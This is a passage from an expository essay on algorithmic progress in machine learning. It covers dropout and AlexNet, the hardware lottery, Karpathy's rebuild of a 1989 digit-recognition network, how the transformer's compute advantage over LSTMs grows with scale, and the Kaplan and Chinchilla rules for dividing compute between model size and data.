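The ImageNet result matters most for the revival, since Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who co-wrote the dropout paper, also built AlexNet, and the network tested in the paper was similar to it. Without dropout, that network had an error rate of 48.6%, worse than the best published rate of 45.7%. Adding dropout brought its error rate clearly below the published one on the same hardware. The comparison favours dropout somewhat, because Hinton and colleagues had chosen the network design that worked best with it. A network designed to work without dropout might have had an error rate below 48.6%.

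AlexNet's developers reported that a smaller convolutional network reached a given training error six times faster with rectified units than with units that have an S-shaped curve. That speedup translates almost directly into less compute. AlexNet did not use Glorot and Bengio's formula for the starting weights, so better initialisation was part of the work surrounding the revival but not part of the winning network.

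Some of the older methods barely worked even after long training. Glorot and Bengio also trained a five-layer network with the sigmoid, a traditional S-shaped function. After five million updates it still got 82.61% of the shape images wrong, while random guessing among the nine possible answers would get about 89% wrong. Its top layer had become stuck early on and never recovered, so it makes little sense to ask how much more compute such a network would need to catch up.

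Rectified units also made pre-training less necessary. Pre-training had seemed essential in 2006, but by 2011 it was losing much of its value, at least where labelled examples were plentiful. Glorot and colleagues found that rectified networks did about equally well with and without it on the two largest datasets. On the two smaller datasets it still helped, lowering the error on handwritten digits from 1.43% to 1.20%. Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016), in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in 2011, likewise found that pre-training added little when the network had suitable units.

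The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolution is itself human knowledge. People designed it because an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

Brooks gave no measurement, but the results on CIFAR-10 suggest that convolution improved accuracy a great deal. The networks without convolution got over half of the photographs wrong, while the convolutional network of Hinton and colleagues got 16.6% wrong before they added dropout. The networks differed in other ways too, so convolution doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, none of the newer techniques changed the error on these photographs by more than three percentage points. Convolution, an idea from the 1980s, seems to have contributed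 more than any of them, which is consistent with both Brooks's argument and the view that the important ideas already existed but needed faster computers.

Cireşan and colleagues recognized handwritten digits without convolution, which seems to support Sutton, but their method still relied on human knowledge. People decided which distortions leave a digit unchanged, and the warped training images taught the network that a slightly shifted or tilted 7 is still a 7. Brooks objects to leaving such choices out of the comparison. In Brooks's view, human ingenuity has moved from the program to the training data, the network's design and the chips, and a fair comparison must count everything a method requires. Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision networks still contain. He and Brooks disagree more about how much built-in knowledge a general method can have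 than about what happened.

Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing and that large training runs were becoming too expensive for universities. But the largest runs kept growing, because companies spent far more money and used chips designed for neural networks. Brooks includes that design work in his list of human contributions.

### Ideas that make more compute usable

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han argued that research on models has mattered mainly because it lets developers use more compute, and less because it achieves the same result with fewer operations. When developers enlarge a network, train it for longer or spread it over more chips, learning signals can vanish or explode, memory can run out, or training can become too slow to be practical. Much of the research removes these obstacles. Patel and Han's examples include more stable starting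 weights and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They compare the change to replacing a sailboat with a container ship, which may be no faster but carries far more cargo.

They offered this as an interpretation of their own small-scale experiment, in which better models had saved only a modest amount of compute. The work around AlexNet gives it some independent support. With the old starting weights, Glorot and Bengio's formula implies that the variance of the learning signal shrinks about 9-fold in a network with two layers, 243-fold with five and 59,000-fold with ten. The width of the layers cancels out of this calculation. The shrinkage was therefore a minor problem for someone with only enough compute for two layers, but a serious one for someone with enough for ten. Dropout also fits the interpretation, because it reduces memorisation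 of the training examples, which is mainly a danger for networks that are large compared with their data.

If Patel and Han are right, the compute-equivalent gain of such an idea is close to 1 at small scale and rises very steeply as networks grow, so a researcher who tested it only on small networks would conclude that it was nearly worthless. On their account, graphics cards made big networks affordable, but developers would have had less reason to buy the cards without techniques for training those networks.

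### Ideas that suit the available chips

Sara Hooker, then at Google, drew attention to the kind of compute available to researchers. Hooker defined a hardware lottery as a case where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Ordinary processors carry out complicated instructions one after another and spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Neural networks mostly need matrix multiplication, which involves a huge number of simple operations that a chip can perform in parallel.

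Researchers understood this by the early 1980s, and some built special machines. But most of those machines, like the main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited programs based on logic, the dominant approach to AI at the time. The chips made for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development. Graphics chips, which had a mass market in video games, happened to be good at matrix multiplication. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats with a project a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

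Graphics chips let researchers run many more operations for neural networks, but few more for methods poorly suited to such chips. Compute therefore grew more for some methods than for others, though Sutton's argument tends to assume that it grows equally for all.

Cireşan and colleagues put the growth in computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold per decade and the advantage of their graphics card at 40-fold. At those rates, ordinary progress would have supplied the same 40-fold gain in roughly five to eight years. By this rough estimate, the lucky fit of graphics chips brought their result forward by several years, which is less than a whole lost generation. Sutton's explanation could therefore still account for much of the revival.

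Hooker worries more about ideas that are losing now. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers. Their popularity encourages chipmakers to optimise for them, while other ways of generating text lack efficient hardware. Neither example proves that a better idea lost, since capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have performed on different hardware.

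Luck also explains less of neural networks' success after 2012 than before. Once the networks had proved their commercial value, companies designed chips around them, starting with the operations they used most. By Hooker's figures, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so companies built chips for ideas that had already succeeded. Those ideas then had more suitable hardware to run on, which helped them succeed further.

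### A 1989 network with modern techniques

Researchers can rarely change the ideas behind an old result while keeping the computer the same. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came close by rebuilding the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had about 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

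The 1989 network got 5.00% of its test images wrong, compared with 4.09% for Karpathy's copy. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits instead, and also had to guess some details of the design. This probably accounts for the difference. Karpathy then added modern techniques one at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Version of the network | Test error |
|---|---|
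| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% |
| With a modern measure of training error | 4.38% |
| With a modern method of updating the parameters | 3.59% |
| With training images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| With dropout and rectified units | 1.59% |
| Rebuilt 1989 network, but with 50,000 training images | 2.74% |
| All the modern techniques and 50,000 training images | 1.25% |

The modern techniques removed about 60% of the errors without making the network larger or giving it new data. They used nearly four times as much training compute because the network needed more passes through the images, but Karpathy found that extra passes alone made little difference. The improved version would have taken about twelve days to train on the 1989 workstation, which was presumably feasible for LeCun's team. At least for this task, then, researchers in 1989 lacked useful ideas as well as fast computers.

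Most of the last improvement came from dropout. Rectified units on their own gave no substantial gain, although they made a large difference in deeper networks. The gain from more data is harder to interpret because the run with 50,000 images made 100 passes through them, compared with 23 through the smaller set, and so used about 30 times as much training compute as the rebuilt original. Karpathy also judged every change on the same test images, which tends to make the changes that are kept look better than they are.

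Cireşan and colleagues ran almost the reverse experiment, using an old algorithm on a modern chip. Together, the two experiments suggest that either new ideas or more compute could greatly reduce the errors of early networks. We can't tell from them which would have helped more, because they used different images and networks. A direct comparison would require training old and new methods on the same images at several sizes.

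Karpathy's network is also too small to test the claim that ideas make large amounts of compute usable. Several later inventions mainly keep very large networks stable during training, and he expected them to matter only at that scale. After making the changes in the table, he ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. In one failed attempt, a miniature transformer for images with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 design could not match the convolutional network.

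## Whether the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with scale

Karpathy improved a network of one fixed size, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes and compared the slopes of their scaling laws. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, because the individual improvements they tested on small models produced a total gain of less than tenfold.

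Gundlach and colleagues changed their total between versions of the paper. The November 2025 version accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023, and their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives that number. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, also uses older figures. The latest version as of November 2026 gives a 3,360-fold gain, and all the fits and totals below come from that version.

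### Three designs at many sizes

The experiment compared a modern transformer, which has components that most developers now use, with a 2017-style transformer and an LSTM. The 2017-style transformer is the same as the modern one except for four older components. The LSTM has a single layer and mostly follows a 2017 recipe that was among the best for LSTMs before transformers replaced them.

All three were trained on C4, a public collection of filtered web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. GPT-2, by comparison, had 1.5 billion. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

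Gundlach and colleagues trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio usually recommended. They explain that stopping too early would hide the best loss a design can reach with a given amount of compute. Training for longer than needed does no harm, because they kept only the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute.

They also tried to tune each design fairly. The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, is the setting that matters most. For every design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short runs, estimated the best rate for each width, and fitted a curve to set the rate for the full runs. They also removed dropout, a part of the 2017 LSTM recipe that had helped when datasets were small. In a test with a small LSTM, removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

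They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

| Design | Coefficient A | Exponent α | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700-fold |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000-fold |

The last column is 2^(1/α), calculated from the rounded exponents. The two transformers' lines are nearly parallel, and the four newer components together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.3. The LSTM's line is much flatter.

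The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating the trend to the compute of notable models in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a factor of 77.

### A gain of 360 or 3,600

When extrapolating further, it is important to state which model's compute is held fixed. This example uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2023 according to the Epoch AI trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. A_T and α_T are the modern transformer's coefficient and exponent, and A_L and α_L are the LSTM's.

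If the LSTM gets compute C, its reducible loss is A_L × C^(−α_L). Solving for the compute with which the transformer reaches the same loss, and dividing C by it, gives

gain = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_T) × C^(1 − α_L/α_T) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28.

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM reaches a reducible loss of about 1.31. The transformer reaches the same loss with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a compute gain of roughly 360×.

If the transformer gets compute C instead, the general formula for two scaling laws gives

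gain ≈ 0.0000094 × C^0.39.

The transformer's reducible loss at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 0.76. An LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, roughly 3,600 times as much compute.

| Compute held fixed (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses it | Gain if the transformer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 94 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 360 | 3,600 |

These numbers are calculated from the rounded fits, and Gundlach and colleagues did not publish them. The rounding is enough to matter, since at a loss of 5.3 the rounded fits give a gain of 6.8 instead of the published 7.9.

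The two figures in the bottom row differ tenfold because they measure different things, not because the experiment is uncertain. The figure of 360 is for a developer with a fixed budget who wants to know how much compute the transformer saves on a result the LSTM could also have reached. The figure of 3,600 is for someone who wants to know how much compute the world would have needed to get today's results without the transformer. The two lines cross at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP, far below any useful training run, so on these fits the transformer is the better choice for practically everyone.

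The slopes also bear on the view that algorithms improve at a rate independent of compute. Gundlach and colleagues put growth in the compute of notable models at 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by about 50% a year if measured at a given level of LSTM compute, or 75% at a given level of transformer compute, even if nobody invents anything. In a statistical fit that leaves out the change of slope, this rise would look like steady algorithmic progress.

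### What makes up the total of 3,360

The total covers the whole path from the LSTM to a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, at the compute of 2023. It is the product of three factors:

- about 352 for replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer whose developers divide compute between model size and data by the rule that Kaplan's team recommended;
- about 3.7 for switching to the rule that Hoffmann's team recommended, another gain that varies with scale;
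- about 2.6 for improvements whose gain is the same at every scale, including a factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature on mixture-of-experts networks.

They attribute 88% of the progress to the two changes whose gains depend on scale. This share is measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes together give a gain of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, and the logarithm of that is 88% of the logarithm of the total gain, 3,360. The switch from the LSTM alone accounts for about 72%.

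Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by holding the older algorithm's compute fixed, but they seem to have calculated their total with the transformer's fixed. With the rounded fits, a 2017-style transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and the better division of compute has a gain of about 1,400 over the LSTM, close to their 1,300. If the LSTM used that compute instead, the gain would be about 230, and the total would fall from 3,360 to about 600. The share due to scale-dependent changes would barely change, at 85%, so it is a more robust finding than the total.

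Even a 3,360-fold total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many smaller innovations could explain the difference. But the 22,000-fold estimate was an extrapolation with a very wide range, so the difference may not be real.

### Earlier studies of the slope

Before this experiment, researchers mostly believed that the exponent depended on the data and that a better design only shifted the line. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Within each field, changing the network's design or training method shifted the line without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Bansal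 and colleagues, which found little difference in exponents between several kinds of transformer and a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

Neither result contradicts the newer one as directly as it seems to. In language, the designs that Hestness and colleagues compared were the LSTM and another recurrent network, and the hybrid in the 2022 study was partly a transformer. Both studies also measured the exponent for data, which is only one part of the exponent for compute. Hoffmann's equation has separate exponents for model size, α, and data, β. When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the reducible loss falls with compute at the exponent

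αβ/(α + β).

With Hoffmann's published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the exponent for compute is 0.154. Suppose another design learned from extra data equally well but made half as good use of extra parameters, so that α was 0.17. Its exponent for compute would be 0.106, although an experiment that varied only the data would find no difference. Nobody has shown that the LSTM has this limitation, but if it does, both sets of measurements could be right.

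Theory also gives a reason to expect the data to set the slope. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) related the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. With more dimensions, a network needs more examples or parameters to cover the space finely. In the paper's experiments, using different images or adding noise changed the exponent considerably, but merging the categories to be recognised did not. The network's design could still affect the exponent, however, because the relevant dimensions are those of the data as a trained network represents them, and two designs could represent the same text differently.

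The first evidence that transformers improve faster with scale than recurrent networks came from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, fitted scaling laws to LSTMs and transformers trained on recorded speech. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformers had the larger exponent. Droppo and Elibol also found that both designs had the same irreducible loss, which supports subtracting a single value for it from every curve, as Gundlach's team did for text. When that team let the irreducible loss vary, the fitted values for all three of its designs were also similar, at close to 1.9.

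Kaplan and colleagues had found a possible cause in 2020. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text in stretches of 1,024 tokens and compared the loss at each position. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later ones. This may be because the LSTM's fixed-size memory loses details that a transformer can still look up. Larger transformers also made better use of the preceding text than smaller ones. If LSTMs improve less at this as they grow, the transformer's advantage should increase with scale. But Kaplan's team compared the two by number of parameters, not by compute, and did not report how the transformer's gain over the LSTM changes with scale.

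### How far the lines can be extended

The experiments covered only small amounts of compute. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extending the line over five orders of magnitude. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called this heroic extrapolation and added that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. He still considers the experiment the most direct evidence that gains grow with compute, and he understood from Hans Gundlach that the project was short of compute.

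If the transformer's compute is held fixed instead, the extrapolation covers more than eight orders of magnitude rather than five, because the LSTM's line must run from the largest LSTM in the experiment to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the 29-fold gain seems to go somewhat past the data. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the rounded fits give the LSTM a loss of about 4.8, which the transformer matches with about 14 times less compute. Comparing the two at a lower loss requires extending the LSTM's line.

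Small errors in the slope produce large errors when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP at their measured values, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses in the measured range. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

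Changing one exponent by only about 0.0065 would change the gap by 25%. Over the LSTM's fitted range, from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP, that would alter the loss by about 0.04. If the larger LSTMs were tuned slightly worse than the smaller ones, enough to raise their loss by 0.04, the total would be several times too high. For comparison, removing dropout changed the loss by 0.6. A mistake that raised every LSTM's loss equally would shift the line without changing its slope, so tuning errors matter here only if they grew or shrank with size.

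Gundlach and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of ±0.001 for the LSTM's exponent. This interval covers only the uncertainty from fitting the curve, and they expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data to matter more. When they tested irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2, the total changed much less than when they varied the exponents. The transformer's exponent is better supported than the LSTM's, because Porian and colleagues (2024) found values between 0.092 and 0.106 in larger experiments, while there was little to compare the LSTM's exponent with.

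Another concern is that the LSTM always had one layer, while the transformers gained layers as they became wider. The published settings imply that about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters belong to the table that converts tokens into numbers and back, leaving only about 1.2 million to process the text and retain information from it. In the largest transformer, about 16 million of the 29 million parameters lie outside this table. Widening a one-layer LSTM therefore mostly enlarges the table, which may be part of the reason its line is so flat. A serious attempt to train an LSTM with 10²² FLOP would surely have used more layers.

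Gundlach and colleagues anticipated this objection and also trained two-layer LSTMs. These did worse than the one-layer version at every size and had a lower exponent, consistent with earlier work favouring one layer in small LSTMs. So the choice of one layer did not put the LSTM at a disadvantage within the experiment, though the result doesn't establish which depth would be best with a hundred thousand times more compute.

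The short stretches of text could bias the comparison in either direction. Kaplan's LSTMs fell behind on later tokens in a stretch of 1,024, and a stretch of 128 leaves out most of those, which would make the experiment understate the transformer's advantage. But Gundlach and colleagues, following the 2017 recipe, passed the LSTM's learning signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, so it had no direct way to learn that a word depended on something 100 tokens earlier. The transformer could learn from the full 128, so the experiment could also overstate its advantage.

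Gundlach and colleagues concede that "golden" tuning settings might exist that would narrow the gap or even change the slopes. They note that researchers took years to find the best way to scale transformers, and that other designs might need as much effort. They add that their models were only slightly smaller than those in the papers that introduced many of these methods.

The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for how much it grows. The speech experiments and Kaplan's comparison by position are both consistent with a widening gap, and no objection so far gives a positive reason to think that the lines are parallel. If they were parallel, the transformer's gain would have stayed near the 7- or 8-fold measured on small models. Nobody has measured whether the gain at the scale of 2023 is really in the hundreds or the thousands.

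### What a count of operations leaves out

An LSTM must process tokens one at a time, because each step depends on the memory from the previous one. A transformer in training can process all the tokens in a stretch of text at once. An LSTM may therefore leave much of a graphics chip idle and take far longer to complete the same number of operations. Developers can partly make up for this by processing many separate stretches of text together, but this only helps up to a point.

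None of this affects the compute-equivalent gain, which counts operations, not the time they take. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that work on parallel processing and on keeping chips busy does not show up in FLOP counts, though it matters just as much for cost. Gundlach and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their measure misses techniques that save time and energy without saving operations. The transformer's practical advantage was therefore probably larger than the FLOP figures suggest. A hypothetical LSTM trained with 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP is useful for defining a gain, but nobody could have trained one in a reasonable time.

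If the transformer won partly because it let developers use large numbers of chips at once, then part of its contribution was to make more compute usable, as Patel and Han argue, and a measure of operations saved will miss that part. The transformer is also an example, in Hooker's sense, of an idea that suited the available hardware.

### Recurrent networks that keep up with transformers

Researchers have since designed recurrent networks that avoid the bottleneck. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. Like the LSTM, it carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, but its memory updates can run in parallel during training. Some of the team work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM.

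Their study was far larger than that of Gundlach's team. It had 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama 2, and both they and the xLSTM models were trained with the same recipe on sequences of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every level of compute.

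Much of the difference comes from the computation required for attention, the operation by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. This computation grows with the square of the text's length, while xLSTM's grows in proportion to the length. Beck and colleagues therefore counted attention operations in full instead of using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which omits them. When they trained each design at its best size for a given amount of compute, the two had nearly the same loss for the same number of parameters. But xLSTM needed fewer operations per token, so the same compute was enough to train a larger model.

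A formula from Kaplan and colleagues indicates how much this matters. Relative to the rest of the network, attention to earlier tokens adds a cost of about

length of text / (12 × width of network).

At 8,192 tokens, that is an extra 89% for a network 768 units wide, but 17% for one 4,096 units wide, a typical width for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the largest transformer that Gundlach's team trained, with a width of 256 and stretches of 128 tokens, the extra was about 4%. So xLSTM's advantage depends on long texts, and for a fixed length the saving in operations should shrink as models get wider. The comparison also used plain transformers, without a mixture of experts or the kinds of attention that many developers have adopted because they need less computation, and measured only loss.

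The xLSTM result doesn't conflict with the flat line of the old LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out recurrent designs from after 2018. If a network with a fixed-size memory can match transformers up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, attention can't be the only way to get good results at that scale, and other parts of the design may help explain the transformer's steeper line. xLSTM has its own way of combining information from different tokens, but it is otherwise built much like a transformer. It has many layers, and between the memory layers it has the same kind of layers that process each token separately. The move from the LSTM to the transformer changed all of these parts at once, so the experiment by Gundlach's team measured their combined effect.

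Beck and colleagues cite other studies of efficient alternatives that suggest the same conclusion. In work by Shen and colleagues (2024), several designs whose computation grows in proportion to text length scaled about as well as transformers. In work by Poli and colleagues (2024), hybrids of such designs with transformers did better than transformers alone. A test that added the transformer's features to an LSTM one at a time, at several sizes, could show which of them changes the slope of the scaling curve.

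## How dividing compute between model size and data became a gain that grows with scale

A developer who has chosen the transformer must still decide how big a model to train. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must be trained on less text. With 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A model that is too small can't capture much of what the text contains, but making it too large leaves too little training text to make use of its size.

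In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter at any budget.

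Gundlach and colleagues count the switch between these rules as an algorithmic improvement, even though it requires no change to the network or the way it learns. It accounts for the factor of 3.7 in their total.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and data from their 400-odd training runs. First, they trained models of various sizes for four different lengths each and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of various sizes at each. For each budget, the graph of loss against model size forms a valley, and its lowest point marks the best size. Third, they fitted their loss formula to all the results.

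| Method | Growth of parameters | Growth of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

They then tested the prediction directly. At 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, about the size they thought the 2020 rule recommended. The main test was against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they built Chinchilla with 70 billion and trained it on nearly five times as much text as Gopher.

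Chinchilla answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 varied BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

The better split probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla's developers also changed how they updated the parameters, kept a more precise copy of them during training and slightly changed how they split text into tokens. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the first two changes clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Gopher and Chinchilla were also the only comparable pair of runs at their scale.

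### The gain at four budgets

To calculate how much compute the new rule saves, Gundlach and colleagues take Hoffmann's published loss formula as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Replacing D, the number of tokens, with C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N, the number of parameters, to zero gives the best split, in which N grows as C^(0.28/0.62), or about C^0.45. With that split, the compute needed to reach a loss L is about

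5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

A developer who follows the 2020 rule instead uses N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. Putting these into the loss formula gives the loss that the developer reaches. The gain is C divided by the compute that the best split would need for the same loss:

gain = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The bracket contains the reducible loss under the 2020 rule. The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little text.

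| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, 2020 rule | Parameters, best split | Tokens, 2020 rule | Tokens, best split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 81 million | 3.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 640 million | 12 billion | 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 43 billion | 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 140 billion | 4 trillion | 18 |

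The gain grows because the 2020 rule's recommended model size moves further from the best size as compute increases. The ratio between the two recommended sizes grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Small errors hardly matter, because the loss changes little near the best size. By the same formula, correcting a model twice the best size gives a gain of only 1.2. At four times the best size the gain is 1.8, and at ten times it is 4.3. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the shortage of text accounts for about nine tenths of the reducible loss under the 2020 rule, and adding parameters cannot reduce that part.

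This gain first shrinks and then grows as compute increases, eventually in rough proportion to the square root of compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes from two straight lines with different slopes. The two rules give the same model size at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the gain is 1. Below that point the 2020 rule makes models too small, and the formula gives a gain of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach's team also offers a simple power law for very large budgets, but it leaves out the parameter term and gives a gain of only 1.05 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the full formula gives 3.7.

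### An error in the correction

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, and found that the constants in the published loss formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse, because it inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

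The published fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. By its rounded constants, even Chinchilla wasted about a sixth of its compute. The refitted formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366,

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other methods do.

Gundlach's team used the old constants. With the new ones, the gains at the four budgets are about 1.1, 1.1, 2.4 and 7.8. The gain still grows with compute, but at 10²⁴ FLOP it is less than half as large as with the old constants. The total of 3,360 would stay the same, because Gundlach's team calculated the gain of a transformer that follows the 2020 rule by reducing the gain of a well-balanced one. A smaller reduction attributes more of the total to replacing the LSTM, whose factor would rise from 352 to about 550.

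The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well, though not precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 at budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that Hoffmann's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. They then introduced deliberate errors into the counts. When they multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio took a new value that was the same at every budget. When they added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters, the ratio drifted as compute grew.

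### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues had made an error much like that subtraction. When they counted a model's parameters, they left out the table that converts tokens into numbers and back, because this made the curves for networks of different depths line up better. The table is a negligible part of a large model but can be most of a small one.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that this choice could account for most of the disagreement. They used Hoffmann's loss formula to simulate models in the size range Kaplan's team had trained, and counted parameters the same way that team had. The best model size then seemed to grow as C^0.74 with the published constants and C^0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's C^0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave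 an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embedding table gave 0.74.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result in larger experiments on two collections of web text, then corrected its faults one at a time. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting it to 0.73 for the amount of text processed at each training step.

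| Version of the experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring this layer understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

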